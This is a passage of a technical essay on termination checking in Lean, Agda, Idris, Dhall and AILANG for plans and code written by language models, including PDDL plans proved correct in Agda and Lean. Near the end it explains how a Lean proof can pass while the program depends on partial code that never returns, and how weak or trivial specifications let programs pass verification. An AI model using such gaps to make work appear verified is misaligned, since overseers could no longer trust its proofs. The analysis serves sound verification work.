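Suppose the server has three pages, with Ash on the first, Birch on the second and Cole on the third. `paged 3 Nothing []` reads all of them, reminds Ash and Cole, and returns `Sent 2`. `paged 2 Nothing []` reads two pages, sends no reminders, and returns `Stopped` with the cursor for the third page and a list containing Ash and Birch. To continue, the runner can pass the returned cursor and list to `paged` with a new limit, provided the server still accepts the cursor.

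Because `Stopped` is a separate form of result, the coverage check requires any Idris function that inspects an `Outcome` to deal with it. The author could have avoided this work by writing the line for `Z` differently:

```
paged Z cursor soFar = remindAll 0 soFar
```

Idris accepts this too. The plan would then remind the customers on the first pages and return, for example, `Sent 1`, which looks the same as the result of a complete run.

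Because the plan now reads every page first, it sends no reminders until the last page has arrived, even when the server works correctly. If the server fails on page 300, nobody receives one. The faulty server that repeats one page now causes 500 useless requests but no mail. If it repeats a page twice and then recovers, the list contains duplicates and Ash gets several reminders, so the plan still needs a test for duplicates.

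### Quicksort with a proof

The script's quicksort finishes on every list, but a checker that compares expressions by their form can't see this. Lean tries structural recursion first and then looks for a proof of its own that the argument gets smaller. Here both attempts fail, so the author has to supply the measure and the proof:

```
def keep (test : Nat → Bool) : List Nat → List Nat
  | []        => []
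  | x :: rest => if test x then x :: keep test rest else keep test rest

theorem keepShort (test : Nat → Bool) (xs : List Nat) :
    (keep test xs).length ≤ xs.length := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => simp [keep]
  | cons x rest ih =>
    simp only [keep]
    split <;> simp only [List.length_cons] <;> omega

def quicksort : List Nat → List Nat
  | []        => []
  | p :: rest =>
      quicksort (keep (· < p) rest) ++ [p] ++ quicksort (keep (p ≤ ·) rest)
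termination_by xs => xs.length
decreasing_by
  all_goals exact Nat.lt_succ_of_le (keepShort _ _)
```

`keep` does the same job as Python's `[x for x in rest if ...]`. The theorem `keepShort` states that the result of `keep` is never longer than its input, and the proof is by induction on the list. An empty list stays empty. For a nonempty list, `split` separates the case where `keep` retains the first element, which adds one to both lengths, from the case where it drops the element, which adds one only to the input's length. `omega`, a procedure for whole-number arithmetic, proves both cases from the assumption `ih` that the claim holds for the rest of the list.

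The `termination_by` line gives the length of the list as the measure. Lean then requires a proof that the length falls at each recursive call. Both proofs have the same form, because `rest` is one shorter than `p :: rest` and `keep` can't make it longer. From these proofs Lean builds the well-founded recursion that was written by hand in the Agda version of `rounds`.

On the list `[40, 10, 70, 40]`, the pivot is the first 40. The recursive calls receive `[10]` and `[70, 40]`, of lengths 1 and 2, down from 4. If the author had written `p < ·` instead of `p ≤ ·`, the second call would receive only `[70]`, and the result, `[10, 40, 70]`, would be missing one of the two invoices for 40. Lean would accept that version with the same proof, since `keepShort` holds for every test. Catching the mistake requires another theorem, such as that the result is as long as the input.

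Dhall can't express this recursion, but a `List/fold` can insert the elements one by one into a sorted list, which takes more comparisons on long lists. A plan rarely needs its own sorting function, because the libraries of all four languages include one, though Dhall's sorts only natural numbers.

### Searching a graph

The search for linked accounts finishes because there are finitely many accounts and the search never removes one from `seen`. But the termination checkers in Agda and Idris examine `todo`, which grows whenever the search reaches a new account.

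An author who doesn't want to write a proof can repeat a simpler step, which adds the direct neighbours of every account found so far. With n accounts, n rounds are always enough, because no reachable account is more than n − 1 links from the start. Dhall can express this as a fold, but the accounts need numbers instead of names, since Dhall can't compare texts. Later rounds repeat the work of earlier ones, so with 1,000 accounts and 3,000 links they can take three million steps, while the Python version follows each link at most once.

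Keeping the original algorithm requires a measure that compares the number of unseen accounts first and the length of `todo` second. When the search reaches a new account, `todo` may grow, but the number of unseen accounts falls. When it meets an account again, that number stays the same and `todo` gets shorter. Agda found a similar ordering for Ackermann's function automatically, but here the number of unseen accounts isn't an argument of the function, so the author has to define it and prove that it falls. The proof relies on every link leading to an account in the table. In Python, a link to an unknown account raises a `KeyError`.

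Either way, the author needs to know the accounts in advance. If the plan discovers them by asking a server for each account's links, it has no total to count down from, so the search needs a limit, as paging does.

The documentation for Bosatsu, another language with restricted recursion, lists the usual repairs, which are fuel, an accessibility proof and the Bove–Capretta method. Bosatsu programs usually use a size or a budget instead of a proof, so programmers have to get the number right.

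### Missing items

Python raises an error if `smallest` comes from an empty list or `emails` has no entry for Ash. The total languages require a decision about these cases before the run. Dhall's `List/head` returns either an element or `None`, as does the equivalent function in Agda's standard library. Idris has both that version and one that requires proof that the list isn't empty. The proof is easy to give for a list written out in the plan, but not for a list that a server will send.

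Lookup by key is harder in Dhall. Dhall accepts `emails.Ash` if `emails` is a record with a field named `Ash`, and reports a type error otherwise. But a plan can't look up a customer whose name arrives as text, so the runner has to find the address and include it in the invoice.

In Lean, the author can write `amounts[0]!` for any type that has a default value. If the list is empty, the program prints an error message and continues with the default, which is 0 for a number and empty text for an address, whereas Python would stop. A plan that looks up a missing customer this way may send a letter to an empty address or treat a missing debt as zero. `amounts[0]?` returns an optional value, so the author has to write the extra branch.

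### Recursion through a map

The function `total` adds up a bill by applying itself to every part. Agda rejects the definition because it passes `total` to `map` without an argument, so the termination checker has nothing to compare with the original input. Idris rejects it for the same reason. Danielsson's stream of numbers failed the productivity check in a similar way.

The repair replaces `map` with a function written for this purpose:

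```
data Part : Set where
  part : Nat → List Part → Part

mutual
  total : Part → Nat
  total (part amount parts) = amount + totalAll parts

  totalAll : List Part → Nat
  totalAll []       = zero
  totalAll (p ∷ ps) = total p + totalAll ps
```

Each function now calls the other on a piece of its input, and Agda accepts the pair. Each additional function over the same tree needs its own helper function for lists.

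Recent versions of Lean accept the original form, written as `parts.map fun g => total g`. When Lean prepares the definition, it adds the fact that each `g` came from `parts`, which lets it prove that `g` is smaller than the whole bill. In Dhall, the bill must be a function like derrickturk's `Person`, and the author supplies only the step that adds an amount to the results for the parts.

A Python dictionary can contain itself, and `total` would then recurse until Python stops it. All of these types also exclude that case, because their values are finite trees and a finite tree can't contain itself.

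### A function stored on its own object

`agent.retry` calls whatever function `agent` holds under the name `retry`, which is `agent.retry` itself. If the server stays down, Python raises a `RecursionError` after about a thousand nested calls.

Writing this with types requires giving the agent a field that holds a function from agents to results. The agent's type then refers to itself on the left of an arrow, like Turner's `Silly`. Agda's positivity check rejects the type, and Idris doesn't count functions that use it as total. Lean's kernel also rejects the type, so marking the function `partial` wouldn't help.

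The usual rewriting stores a name in the object instead of a function, and one ordinary function decides what each name means. This technique is called defunctionalisation. With an added command `CheckServer`, it looks like this in Idris:

```
data Handler = Retry | GiveUp

handle : (triesLeft : Nat) -> Handler -> Plan String
handle _     GiveUp = Done "gave up"
handle Z     Retry  = Done "out of tries"
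handle (S k) Retry  =
  CheckServer (\down => if down then handle k Retry else Done "ready")
```

The loop hidden in the object is now an ordinary recursion, so it needs a limit. Adding a handler means changing both the type and the function, but the coverage check reports any handler missing from the function.

### Running code that did not exist before

The last line of the script runs a program that the model has only just written. For a total language to do this with its own programs, it would need an evaluator written in itself, a function `eval` such that `eval(n, x)` is the result of program number n on input x. The argument against it, given briefly in connection with Turner's work, is called a diagonal argument, and a few invented programs show where the name comes from:

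```
                         input 0   input 1   input 2
program 0: always 5         5         5         5
program 1: double           0         2         4
program 2: add 3            3         4         5

d(n) = eval(n, n) + 1       6         3         6
```

The function d goes down the diagonal of the table and adds one, so it differs from program 0 on input 0, from program 1 on input 1, and so on. If the language contains `eval`, d is itself a program in the language and has a number, say 17, so d(17) would have to equal d(17) + 1. In Python, the same definition leads to no contradiction because d(17) would never return. *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* (Ding and Zhang, 2024) states the general result that no class of total computable functions that can express steps such as "+1" can contain a universal function for itself.

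*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) nevertheless presents a self-interpreter for System Fω, in which every program finishes. Winitzki identifies this calculus as Dhall's core. The result doesn't contradict the argument, because d uses n both as a program and as that program's input, which works if every program is a number. In Brown and Palsberg's system, a program's code carries the program's type, so the code of a function on numbers has a different type from a number. An equivalent of d would have to apply a function to its own code, which the type checker rejects.

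Slides by Érdi (2015), *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, explain how the simplest version of the interpreter works. The code of a program must be in normal form, so that it counts as data, and different programs must have different codes. The expression `double 4` can't be its own code, because it would compute to 8. Its code instead has a placeholder in front of the function:

```
program      double 4
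code         λmark. (mark double) 4
unquote      λq. q (λx. x)
```

No part of the code can be computed while `mark` is unknown. `unquote` replaces `mark` with a function that returns its argument unchanged, which gives back `double 4`, and that can run. This interpreter removes the placeholders but doesn't read a program's text. Érdi distinguishes it from a reducer, which would take the text "3 + 5" and return the text "8". Brown and Palsberg also built a more elaborate code that supports several operations, such as measuring a program's size.

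In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, Andrej Bauer (2016) found that Brown and Palsberg's definition of a self-interpreter was very permissive. He used it to construct one for Gödel's System T, a much weaker calculus than theirs, and said the same could be done for practically any total language that can encode numbers and pairs. He called his construction an abuse of the definition and asked for a better definition.

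Ding and Zhang studied a definition closer to everyday interpreters. Their interpreter takes code of a single type, as if it were text, checks the types itself, and returns either the code of the result or a value that signals a type error. They show that System Fω can't contain both such an interpreter and a function that joins the code of a program to the code of its input, which for text amounts to concatenation. If it did, a program could apply the interpreter to its own code, and the result would be a finite expression that contained its own complete code and one more symbol, which is impossible.

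A language model outputs text, which has no guaranteed type until a checker has read it. So `exec` corresponds to Ding and Zhang's case, and Brown and Palsberg's interpreter doesn't make `exec` possible.

One way to replace `exec` is to have the plan pass the new code to a tool. All four checkers accept this, but their guarantees don't cover what the tool does. If the tool checks the new code before running it, each piece is safe by the checker's standard, but if plans can request further plans, the series may never end.

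Alternatively, the model can answer in a small command language, such as a list of `Archive` and `Remind` commands, which the plan processes with a fold. Everything then stays within the checker's guarantee, but the model can do only what the author has provided commands for.

The remaining choice is an evaluator with fuel. *fuelled self reducer*, a paper about the language Primrose, reports one for System T, written in System T itself. Fuel removes the contradiction. Suppose `eval` gets a fixed amount of fuel, and d returns 0 when the fuel runs out. If d, applied to its own number, got an answer from `eval`, that answer would again have to be one greater than itself. So the fuel must run out, however much there is, and d returns 0. But when the fuel runs out, the plan has no way to distinguish a program that needed a little more from one that would never have finished.

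### AILANG, a language without loops for model-written code

AILANG, unlike the four languages, was designed for code written by models. Its documentation describes it as an experimental language for AI-assisted development. It has no `for` or `while` loops, and a function's type declares whether it may use the console, files, the clock or the network.

In *Why AILANG Has No Loops*, AILANG recommends folds and recursion as replacements. For example, a loop that adds up the elements of `xs` becomes `foldl(xs, 0, \acc, x. acc + x)`. The page pairs five kinds of loop with rewritings:

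- repeating something a fixed number of times
- combining a list into one value
- finding the first match
- keeping running totals
- filtering a list while transforming it

All five go through a range or a list that exists before the loop starts. The page doesn't show how to rewrite a loop whose end depends on a server's response.

It also says that "all recursion must be provably terminating". It gives a factorial function that calls itself on `n - 1` as a valid example, because n − 1 is less than n, and marks a function whose body is `loop(n + 1)` as rejected. The rule as explained wouldn't be enough even if the compiler enforced it, because the argument is an integer, so a function that always calls itself on `n - 1` passes zero and continues through the negative numbers forever. Turner's rule avoids this because natural numbers stop at zero.

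The rest of the documentation suggests that the compiler doesn't enforce the rule. AILANG's teaching prompt for models, written for version 0.3.12, presents as correct code a different `loop`, which prints n and calls `loop(n + 1)` until n exceeds 10. This loop finishes, but its recursive call is the one that the rationale page marks as rejected. A later version of the prompt still contains it. The documentation also lists a quicksort among the examples that run successfully, with no mention of a termination proof, and advertises recursion with "stack overflow protection". This protection acts at run time, and a language that had already proved termination would need it only for recursion that is finite but too deep.

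AILANG does reject the anonymous form of self-application. According to its list of known limitations, the type checker reports an infinite type when a program applies a function to itself. The recommended alternative is named recursion, which again allows a program to run forever.

By May 2026, AILANG could also verify contracts, which are conditions on a function's inputs and results. AILANG's *smt* (2026), the documentation for the package that does this, describes a translation into formulas for Z3, an automatic solver. By default, the package doesn't handle functions that call themselves. On request, it replaces the recursion with a chain of one to ten copies of the function. This tests what the function returns but doesn't show that every run ends.

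When a verified function calls one that the package can't expand, such as a recursive function, the package can assume that the called function's contract holds. If nothing else has checked that contract, a missing termination proof can cause the same problem as in a proof language. A function that calls itself forever never returns a wrong result, so it never violates its contract, even if the contract specifies an impossible result. A caller that relies on that contract could then pass verification whatever it does.

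Vera is another language for model-written code. Its rules for models require every recursive function to have a `decreases()` clause, which names a quantity that falls with each call, much like Lean's `termination_by`. AILANG's example functions have no such clause, so a model can write `loop(n + 1)` without giving a reason why the recursion will end.

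## Plans from a classical planner checked in Agda

The invoice plan is an invented example. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at Heriot-Watt University and the University of St Andrews used Agda to check plans produced by a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. Such planners date from the 1970s and don't involve a language model.

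### A planning problem in PDDL

Drew McDermott and colleagues published the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) in 1998 to give planners a standard input language. A task in PDDL has two parts. The domain lists the predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of some objects, and the possible actions. The problem lists the objects, the start state and the goal. This small taxi company is adapted from Hill, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Actions You Can Handle*:

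```
(define (domain taxis)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types taxi person place)
  (:predicates
    (taxi-at ?t - taxi ?x - place)
    (person-at ?p - person ?x - place))
  (:action drive
    :parameters (?t - taxi ?from ?to - place)
    :precondition (taxi-at ?t ?from)
    :effect (and (not (taxi-at ?t ?from)) (taxi-at ?t ?to)))
  (:action carry
    :parameters (?t - taxi ?p - person ?from ?to - place)
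    :precondition (and (taxi-at ?t ?from) (person-at ?p ?from))
    :effect (and (not (taxi-at ?t ?from)) (not (person-at ?p ?from))
                 (taxi-at ?t ?to) (person-at ?p ?to))))

(define (problem morning)
  (:domain taxis)
  (:objects taxi1 taxi2 - taxi
            ann cara - person
            station hotel airport - place)
  (:init (taxi-at taxi1 station) (taxi-at taxi2 airport)
         (person-at ann station) (person-at cara airport))
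  (:goal (and (taxi-at taxi1 hotel)
              (person-at ann airport) (person-at cara station))))
```

An action's precondition must hold before the action, and its effect lists only what changes. All other facts stay as they were. Any fact missing from the start state counts as false. A planner could solve this problem with three actions:

| After | taxi1 | taxi2 | Ann | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
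| the start | station | airport | station | airport |
| `carry taxi2 cara airport station` | station | station | station | station |
| `drive taxi1 station hotel` | hotel | station | station | station |
| `carry taxi2 ann station airport` | hotel | airport | airport | station |

The goal has to mention anything that must not change. In an example from *PDDL*, the language's original definition, someone wants a dictionary and a briefcase at the office but wants the paycheck in the briefcase to stay at home, so the goal also gives the paycheck's location. Without that condition, a plan that took the paycheck to the office would count as correct, just as Meijer's workflow could delete every text file.

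In PDDL, the invoice plan would be just two `remind` actions if Ash's and Cole's invoices are overdue in the start state and the goal is for both to have received a reminder. The plan has no branches for different server replies, so somebody has to fetch the invoices before the planner starts.

### The plan as an Agda term

Schwaab, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2019), in *Proof-Carrying Plans*, translated planning problems into Agda. A plan becomes a list of actions, and a type expresses the claim that the list leads from the start to the goal. The 2021 version of this type, simplified and with different names, looks like this:

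```
data _leadsTo_by_ : World → Goal → List Action → Set where
  halt : {w : World} {g : Goal} →
         w satisfies g →
         w leadsTo g by []
  seq  : {w : World} {g : Goal} {a : Action} {rest : List Action} →
         w satisfies precondition a →
         update (effects a) w leadsTo g by rest →
         w leadsTo g by (a ∷ rest)
```

A `World` is a list of the facts that are currently true. An empty plan leads to the goal if the world already satisfies the goal (the `halt` rule). A plan that begins with action `a` leads to the goal if the world meets `a`'s precondition and the rest of the plan leads to the goal from the updated world (the `seq` rule).

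A proof for the taxi plan uses `seq` three times and `halt` once. If the planner had put Ann's trip first, the first `seq` would need evidence that taxi2 is at the station. But taxi2 is at the airport, so that plan would have no proof.

This approach removes the need to trust the planner. Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020), in *Proof-Carrying Plans*, a paper with the same main title, note that nobody had fully verified a mainstream planner. They wrote a Lisp program that translates the PDDL files into Agda and generates the proof. Agda rejects any incorrect proof the program generates. A mistake in translating the domain is more serious, because if the program left out a precondition, Agda would correctly check the plan against the wrong rules.

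PDDL already had a validator, VAL, an ordinary program that goes through a plan's finite list of actions and tests each precondition. The Agda work adds a proof that any plan that passes the check reaches the goal under the domain's rules. This proof needs a definition of what it means to run a plan.

### Action handlers

An action handler is a function that takes an action and a world and returns the world after the action:

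```
Handler : Set
Handler = Action → World → World

execute : List Action → Handler → World → World
execute []         handle w = w
execute (a ∷ rest) handle w = execute rest handle (handle a w)
```

The standard handler applies the effects from the domain. With this handler, `execute` turns the first row of the taxi table into the last.

A handler is well-formed if, whenever an action's precondition holds, it produces the action's listed effects and leaves other facts unchanged. The main theorem is that if there is a proof that a plan leads from the start to the goal, then running the plan with any well-formed handler, in any world that satisfies the start description, gives a world that satisfies the goal. The Agda proof of this theorem is by induction on the proof about the plan, with one case for each rule.

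The standard handler only updates a list of facts about the taxis. Agda can compile the plans to Haskell or to an executable program, and Hill and colleagues suggest running such programs on robots. A robot's handler would have to operate motors, and the theorem would apply only if the robot always did what the domain description says. In their 2021 paper, the researchers considered simulation the most promising use, partly because industries such as car manufacturing strictly regulate which programming languages developers may use.

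### Energy in the handler's type

A handler's type can also include conditions that the planner didn't consider. The 2020 paper introduces a handler that uses one unit of energy for each action:

```
data Energy : Nat → Set where
  en : (n : Nat) → Energy n

EnergyHandler : Set
EnergyHandler =
  {n : Nat} → Action → World × Energy (suc n) → World × Energy n
```

The handler takes a world with n + 1 units of energy and returns a world with n units. It can't act on a world with no energy, just as a function on `Vec A (suc m)` can't receive an empty list.

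Suppose that the taxis share two units of energy, and that `a1`, `a2` and `a3` are the three actions of the taxi plan:

```
handle a3 (handle a2 (handle a1 (w , en 2)))
```

The first action leaves one unit and the second leaves none. The third needs a world with at least one unit, so Agda rejects the expression.

However, a general function for running plans doesn't have to reject the plan at this stage. The one in Hill and colleagues' 2021 paper accepts a plan of any length with any amount of energy. Before each action, it checks whether there is energy left. With two units, it would take Cara to the station and taxi1 to the hotel, and then return an error containing Ann's trip and the current world. To make Agda reject the plan before it runs, the function's type has to mention the plan's length:

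```
executeAll : {n : Nat} (plan : List Action) → EnergyHandler →
             World × Energy (length plan + n) → World × Energy n
executeAll []         handle s = s
executeAll (a ∷ rest) handle s = executeAll rest handle (handle a s)
```

The taxi plan has length 3, so it needs an energy of 3 + n, and `en 2` doesn't have that type.

The researchers check energy during the run because a taxi that has to drive around roadworks uses more than expected at planning time. For a realistic system, they suggest measuring the remaining energy as the plan proceeds. The rule of one unit per action is a simplification, and the type enforces little else. A handler that subtracts one unit but leaves every taxi where it was has the same type, and other code can create a fresh `en 100`.

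Unlike Turner's fuel, the energy isn't needed to make the function stop. It represents a physical resource.

### A handler that requires a proof

The second example in the 2021 paper is a rule for distributing passengers fairly between male and female drivers, which the researchers thought standard PDDL probably couldn't express. The handler takes an extra argument, a proof that the next action respects the rule. The function that runs the plan tries to construct this proof before each action and stops with an error if it can't.

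Suppose one of three drivers is a woman. Women then make up 33 per cent of the drivers, rounded down. With the rule's margin set to 10, their minimum share of trips is 33 − 3 = 30 per cent. The rule takes effect after ten trips per driver, which is the thirtieth trip here. The run continues if the woman has driven 9 of the 30 trips, which is exactly 30 per cent, but stops if she has driven 8, which is 26 per cent. A short plan like the one for Ann and Cara would end before the rule took effect.

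The proof concerns the numbers the function passes to the handler. The handler's type doesn't ensure that these numbers match the trips actually made, and the researchers acknowledge relying on the surrounding function to update them correctly. A similar handler could require proof that a customer hasn't received a reminder this week, which would stop the daily invoice plan from writing to Ash every day.

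### Where totality matters

These plans trivially finish because each is a finite list that `execute` goes through once. PDDL actions contain no loops or recursion, so neither the paged nor the daily variant of the invoice plan fits this format. The 2020 paper leaves loops and endless behaviour to future work. Each list also solves only one problem, and a program that solved every problem in a domain would usually need recursion.

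Totality matters for the handlers and the proofs. The coverage check ensures that the domain's rules define the effects of every action, and a total handler returns a world for each, so running a plan can't get stuck partway. The proofs depend on totality even more. Without a termination checker, a circular definition could certify the taxi plan that puts Ann's trip first, or prove the main theorem, whose proof is a recursive function.

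But the first version had a gap that these checks didn't cover. Schwaab and colleagues assumed as an axiom that no state contains both a fact and its negation, in order to construct a well-formed handler. In an appendix, they defined an action called `naughty`, whose effects make `handEmpty` both true and false, and Agda accepted a plan consisting of this action. Combined with the axiom, the action gave a proof of the empty type, from which it follows that any plan reaches any goal. All the definitions were total, and the false axiom alone caused the problem. Agda's `--safe` option would reject such an axiom if it were a `postulate`.

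The 2020 version replaced the axiom with rules that apply only to states without contradictions. It rejects a plan to move a car from the museum to the museum, because the move's effects would require the car to be both there and not there. According to Hill and colleagues, PDDL doesn't fix the order in which effects apply, so the car ends up at the museum in some planners but not in others.

The 2021 version stores only the true facts, so a world can't contradict itself. It also drops the rule that rejected the museum trip. Its update function applies the effects from last to first. If taxi1 drives from the station to the station, the function first adds the fact that the taxi is there and then removes it, so the taxi is nowhere. Agda would accept a plan with this step if neither the goal nor a later action needed the taxi.

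### Tests and limits

In 2019, the researchers tested their method on two domains. One was a parcel delivery problem. In the other, a robot had to stack three blocks, which took four actions. The proof for the blocks takes up about fifty lines, mostly because it has to identify each fact by its position in a list. The 2020 version generated its proofs automatically, and the researchers timed it on one plan from each of four standard domains, using a desktop computer:

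| Domain | Actions in the plan | Generating the proof | Checking it in Agda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 10 | 0.03 s | 10.33 s |
| Logistics | 24 | 0.07 s | 28.86 s |
| Satellite | 9 | 0.03 s | 15.66 s |
| Mprime | 11 | 0.09 s | 42.02 s |

The researchers blame the slow checking on the generated proofs, not on Agda. In the 2020 version, a proof has to apply a separate rule to carry each unchanged fact past each action. The Logistics proof applies this rule 838 times and all other rules only 49 times. The researchers conclude that the method scales to more complicated domains. One plan per domain is weak evidence for that, especially since the 11-action plan for Mprime took longer than the 24-action plan for Logistics. They also don't report how often the checker caught a planner's mistake.

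In early experiments, Agda rejected many good plans. An action's effects in PDDL list only what the action changes, but under the 2020 rules they described the state afterwards. When the robot picked up a block, the state no longer included the fact that nothing was on top of that block, so later actions that needed this fact failed. The translator now adds such facts to the effects.

The researchers name several limits:

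- The method covers only part of PDDL and leaves out actions that overlap in time.
- The 2021 examples went into Agda by hand, because the automatic translation no longer matched the new definitions.
- An author has to write the types for rules such as fairness in Agda, and usually separately for each domain.
- When a plan breaks such a rule, the system reports an error but can't repair the plan or tell the planner what to avoid.

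Hill's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Planning problems as types, plans as programs*, continues this line of work and presents several automated systems for checking plans in Agda.

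## Plans and proofs written by a language model in Lean

The Agda plans for taxis and blocks each solved one task. Nobody can check a recursive program meant to solve every task in a domain by going through its actions, because there are infinitely many tasks. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote such programs in Lean and proved that they always work. Lean accepts a proof about a recursive program only if it has accepted the recursion, which it can do in several ways.

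### How Lean treats recursion

If a definition has no annotation, Lean looks for an argument that gets structurally smaller, or else for a measure that falls. Lean's reference manual shows how much the form of the definition matters, using a function that counts down from a number:

```
def countdown (n : Nat) : List Nat :=
  match n with
  | 0     => []
  | k + 1 => k :: countdown k
```

Lean accepts this as structural recursion because `k` is a part of `k + 1`. The next version computes the same lists, but Lean rejects it:

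```
def countdown (n : Nat) : List Nat :=
  if n == 0 then []
  else
    let k := n - 1
    k :: countdown k
```

`k` is the result of a subtraction, so Lean needs a proof that n − 1 is smaller than n. That is false for 0, because subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero in Lean, so the proof depends on the test in the second line. The operator `==` returns a truth value, and Lean's automatic search doesn't derive from it that n isn't 0. With `=` instead, the test supplies that fact directly, and Lean finds the proof. The error message for the rejected version includes the unproved claim, `n - 1 < n`, which a model can use to repair the code.

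Lean's kernel can evaluate a structurally recursive function fairly efficiently, but it is often slow to evaluate a function whose termination is proved with a decreasing measure, because it has to work through proofs that can be very large. Authors who want to prove things about a plan therefore have a reason to prefer structural recursion.

Lean's blog offers `partial` to programmers who would rather not worry about recursion. This function counts the steps in the Collatz loop, which nobody has proved to end for every number:

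```
partial def steps (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n ≤ 1 then 0
  else 1 + steps (if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1)
```

Compiled code runs `steps` as usual, and `steps 6` returns 8. In a proof, though, Lean treats `steps` as an unknown function from numbers to numbers. Nobody can prove that `steps 1` is 0, although this is clear from the second line. One can prove only what holds for every such function, such as that `steps 6` is at least 0.

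If a function returns an optional value, its author can have Lean define it as a partial fixpoint. Lean then proves that the function satisfies its own equation, even if it doesn't finish for every input. If `steps` returned an optional number, `steps 1 = some 0` would be provable this way. Lean also generates a theorem for proving that any number the function returns has a given property, but such a proof doesn't show that the function returns.

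Lean requires `unsafe` on every definition that refers to an unsafe one, but a definition that refers to a `partial` one doesn't have to be marked `partial`. *PastaLean* (2026) describes a translator from Python to Lean that uses this difference. When a Python function contains a recursive helper that Lean can't prove terminates, the translator moves the helper out of the function and marks only the helper as `partial`. If the helper stayed in a `where` clause, the outer function would also be `partial`, and no proof could unfold the outer function.

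In Idris, a function that calls a non-total function, directly or indirectly, does not count as total. In Lean, an unmarked function may call a partial one, so a reviewer has to search everything a plan uses for partial functions. The reviewer should also look for functions whose compiled version the author has replaced, because the program that runs may then differ from the one the proofs describe, as with Agda's `COMPILE`.

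### From one task to a whole domain

A generalised plan is a program that solves every task in a planning domain. In earlier work, language models wrote generalised plans in Python that solved all the test tasks in 14 benchmark domains. A test set is finite, so the researchers had to analyse the programs by hand to find out whether they solved every possible task in their domains. Stein and colleagues replaced this analysis with a proof that Lean checks.

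In one domain, called Spanner, Bob walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where he must tighten all the loose nuts. Spanners lie along the path, and each can tighten only one nut. The strategy is to pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut.

A Python program translates the PDDL domain into Lean without using a language model. Each object becomes a number, and each predicate becomes a function that returns true or false. The actions become a type with one constructor each for walking, picking up a spanner and tightening a nut. Two functions, `actionPre` and `actionApply`, define when an action is possible and what it changes. Lean's coverage check requires both to handle every action. A walk that starts and ends at the same place leaves Bob where he is, whereas in Agda a taxi that drove from the station to the station ended up nowhere.

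The generalised plan is a function called `solve`, which takes a start state and a goal and returns a list of actions. The model also has to prove this theorem (slightly reformatted):

```
theorem solveComplete (s : State) (g : Goal) :
    ValidInit s → ValidGoal s g →
      ValidPlan (solve s g) s ∧
      SatisfiesGoal (runPlan (solve s g) s) g
```

`ValidInit` and `ValidGoal` are conditions that describe the tasks in the domain. For every start state and goal that meet these conditions, each action in the list must be possible when it is reached, and the state after the last action must satisfy the goal.

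Lean checks the proof but can't check the translation from PDDL, which happens outside Lean. Stein and colleagues argue on paper that the translation preserves the meaning of a domain. The translation covers a part of PDDL without action costs, in which conditions and effects are lists of facts or negated facts.

### Why the Spanner program finishes

The model wrote nine definitions for this domain. These are the central ones, shortened and with simpler names:

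```
def traverse (fuel : Nat) (place man : Obj) (s : State) : Build :=
  let got := collectAt s.statics.objects place man s
  match fuel with
  | 0     => got
  | k + 1 =>
    match nextPlace got.state place with
    | none      => got
    | some next =>
      let step := PlanAction.walk place next man
      let rest := traverse k next man (actionApply step got.state)
      { rest with actions := got.actions ++ step :: rest.actions }

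def solve (s : State) (g : Goal) : List PlanAction :=
  let man     := findMan s
  let trip    := traverse s.statics.objects.length (findPlace s man) man s
  let repairs := tightenAll s.statics.objects trip.location man trip.state
  trip.actions ++ repairs.actions
```

A `Build` holds the actions so far, the resulting state and Bob's location. `collectAt` goes through the list of objects and picks up every usable spanner at the current place. `tightenAll` goes through the same list and tightens every loose nut for which Bob has a spanner. Both functions are structurally recursive on the list.

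The walk has no list to follow, because `nextPlace` looks up the next place in the state. The paged invoice plan had the same problem with its page markers. The model solved it by adding an argument named `fuel`, which makes the recursion structural, so Lean accepts it without a measure. `solve` sets the fuel to the number of objects in the task.

A task with two spanners, two nuts and two places between the shed and the gate has nine objects, counting Bob:

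```
fuel 9   shed    walk to place 1
fuel 8   place 1 pick up spanner 2, walk to place 2
fuel 7   place 2 pick up spanner 1, walk to the gate
fuel 6   gate    no next place, so the walk ends
         gate    tighten nut 1 with spanner 1, nut 2 with spanner 2
```

Lean would have accepted the function with any other amount of fuel. If `solve` always started with 2 units of fuel, Bob would stop at place 2, but `tightenAll` would still add two actions to the list that have Bob tightening nuts that are at the gate. The theorem rules out this mistake because its proof has to show that the fuel is sufficient for every valid task. The fuel is sufficient because the conditions exclude circular paths, so Bob never visits a place twice and needs fewer walks than there are places.

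The Agda version of `rounds` with fuel lacked such a guarantee. In Spanner, the model used fuel to avoid a termination proof, but proving the theorem still required part of that work.

The program's `findMan` function searches the objects for a man, and the coverage check requires it to return a result even when there is none. The model wrote it to return object 0 in that case, whatever it is. This choice is arbitrary, but it can't make the plan fail on a valid task, because the theorem covers all valid tasks.

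### Termination and correctness are separate

Lean would also accept this program:

```
def solve (s : State) (g : Goal) : List PlanAction := []
```

This version of `solve` returns a list for every input, so it is total, but it solves no task that has a loose nut. The totality check accepts both this version and the model's program. Telling them apart requires the theorem, which is false for this version.

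The theorem has two parts because `runPlan` is total as well. It applies every action, whether or not the action is possible. If a plan has Bob tighten both nuts while he is still in the shed, `runPlan` returns a state in which both nuts are tight, so `SatisfiesGoal` holds but `ValidPlan` fails. The same would happen with the plan that has too little fuel.

It is also possible to have the theorem without termination. Suppose that `planA` and `planB` are both correct for every valid task, and differ only in the order in which Bob tightens the nuts:

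```
partial def search (n : Nat) : Bool := search (n + 1)

def solve (s : State) (g : Goal) : List PlanAction :=
  if search 0 then planA s else planB s
```

A model could prove the theorem for this program, because in a proof `search 0` is an unknown truth value and the list is correct whether that value is true or false. But the compiled program would run `search` forever and never return a list. So whoever accepts a plan needs both the theorem and a check that the plan doesn't depend on any partial code.

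Total functions can also make a theorem weaker than it looks. *WybeCoder* (2026) criticises the Lean benchmark Clever, whose specifications include the claim that the program's output exists. This claim is trivial because Lean functions always have a value in proofs.

A worse case is a claim that seems to limit what the plan does. An author might state that the invoice plan sends exactly as many reminders as there are overdue invoices, and write it as a difference:

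```
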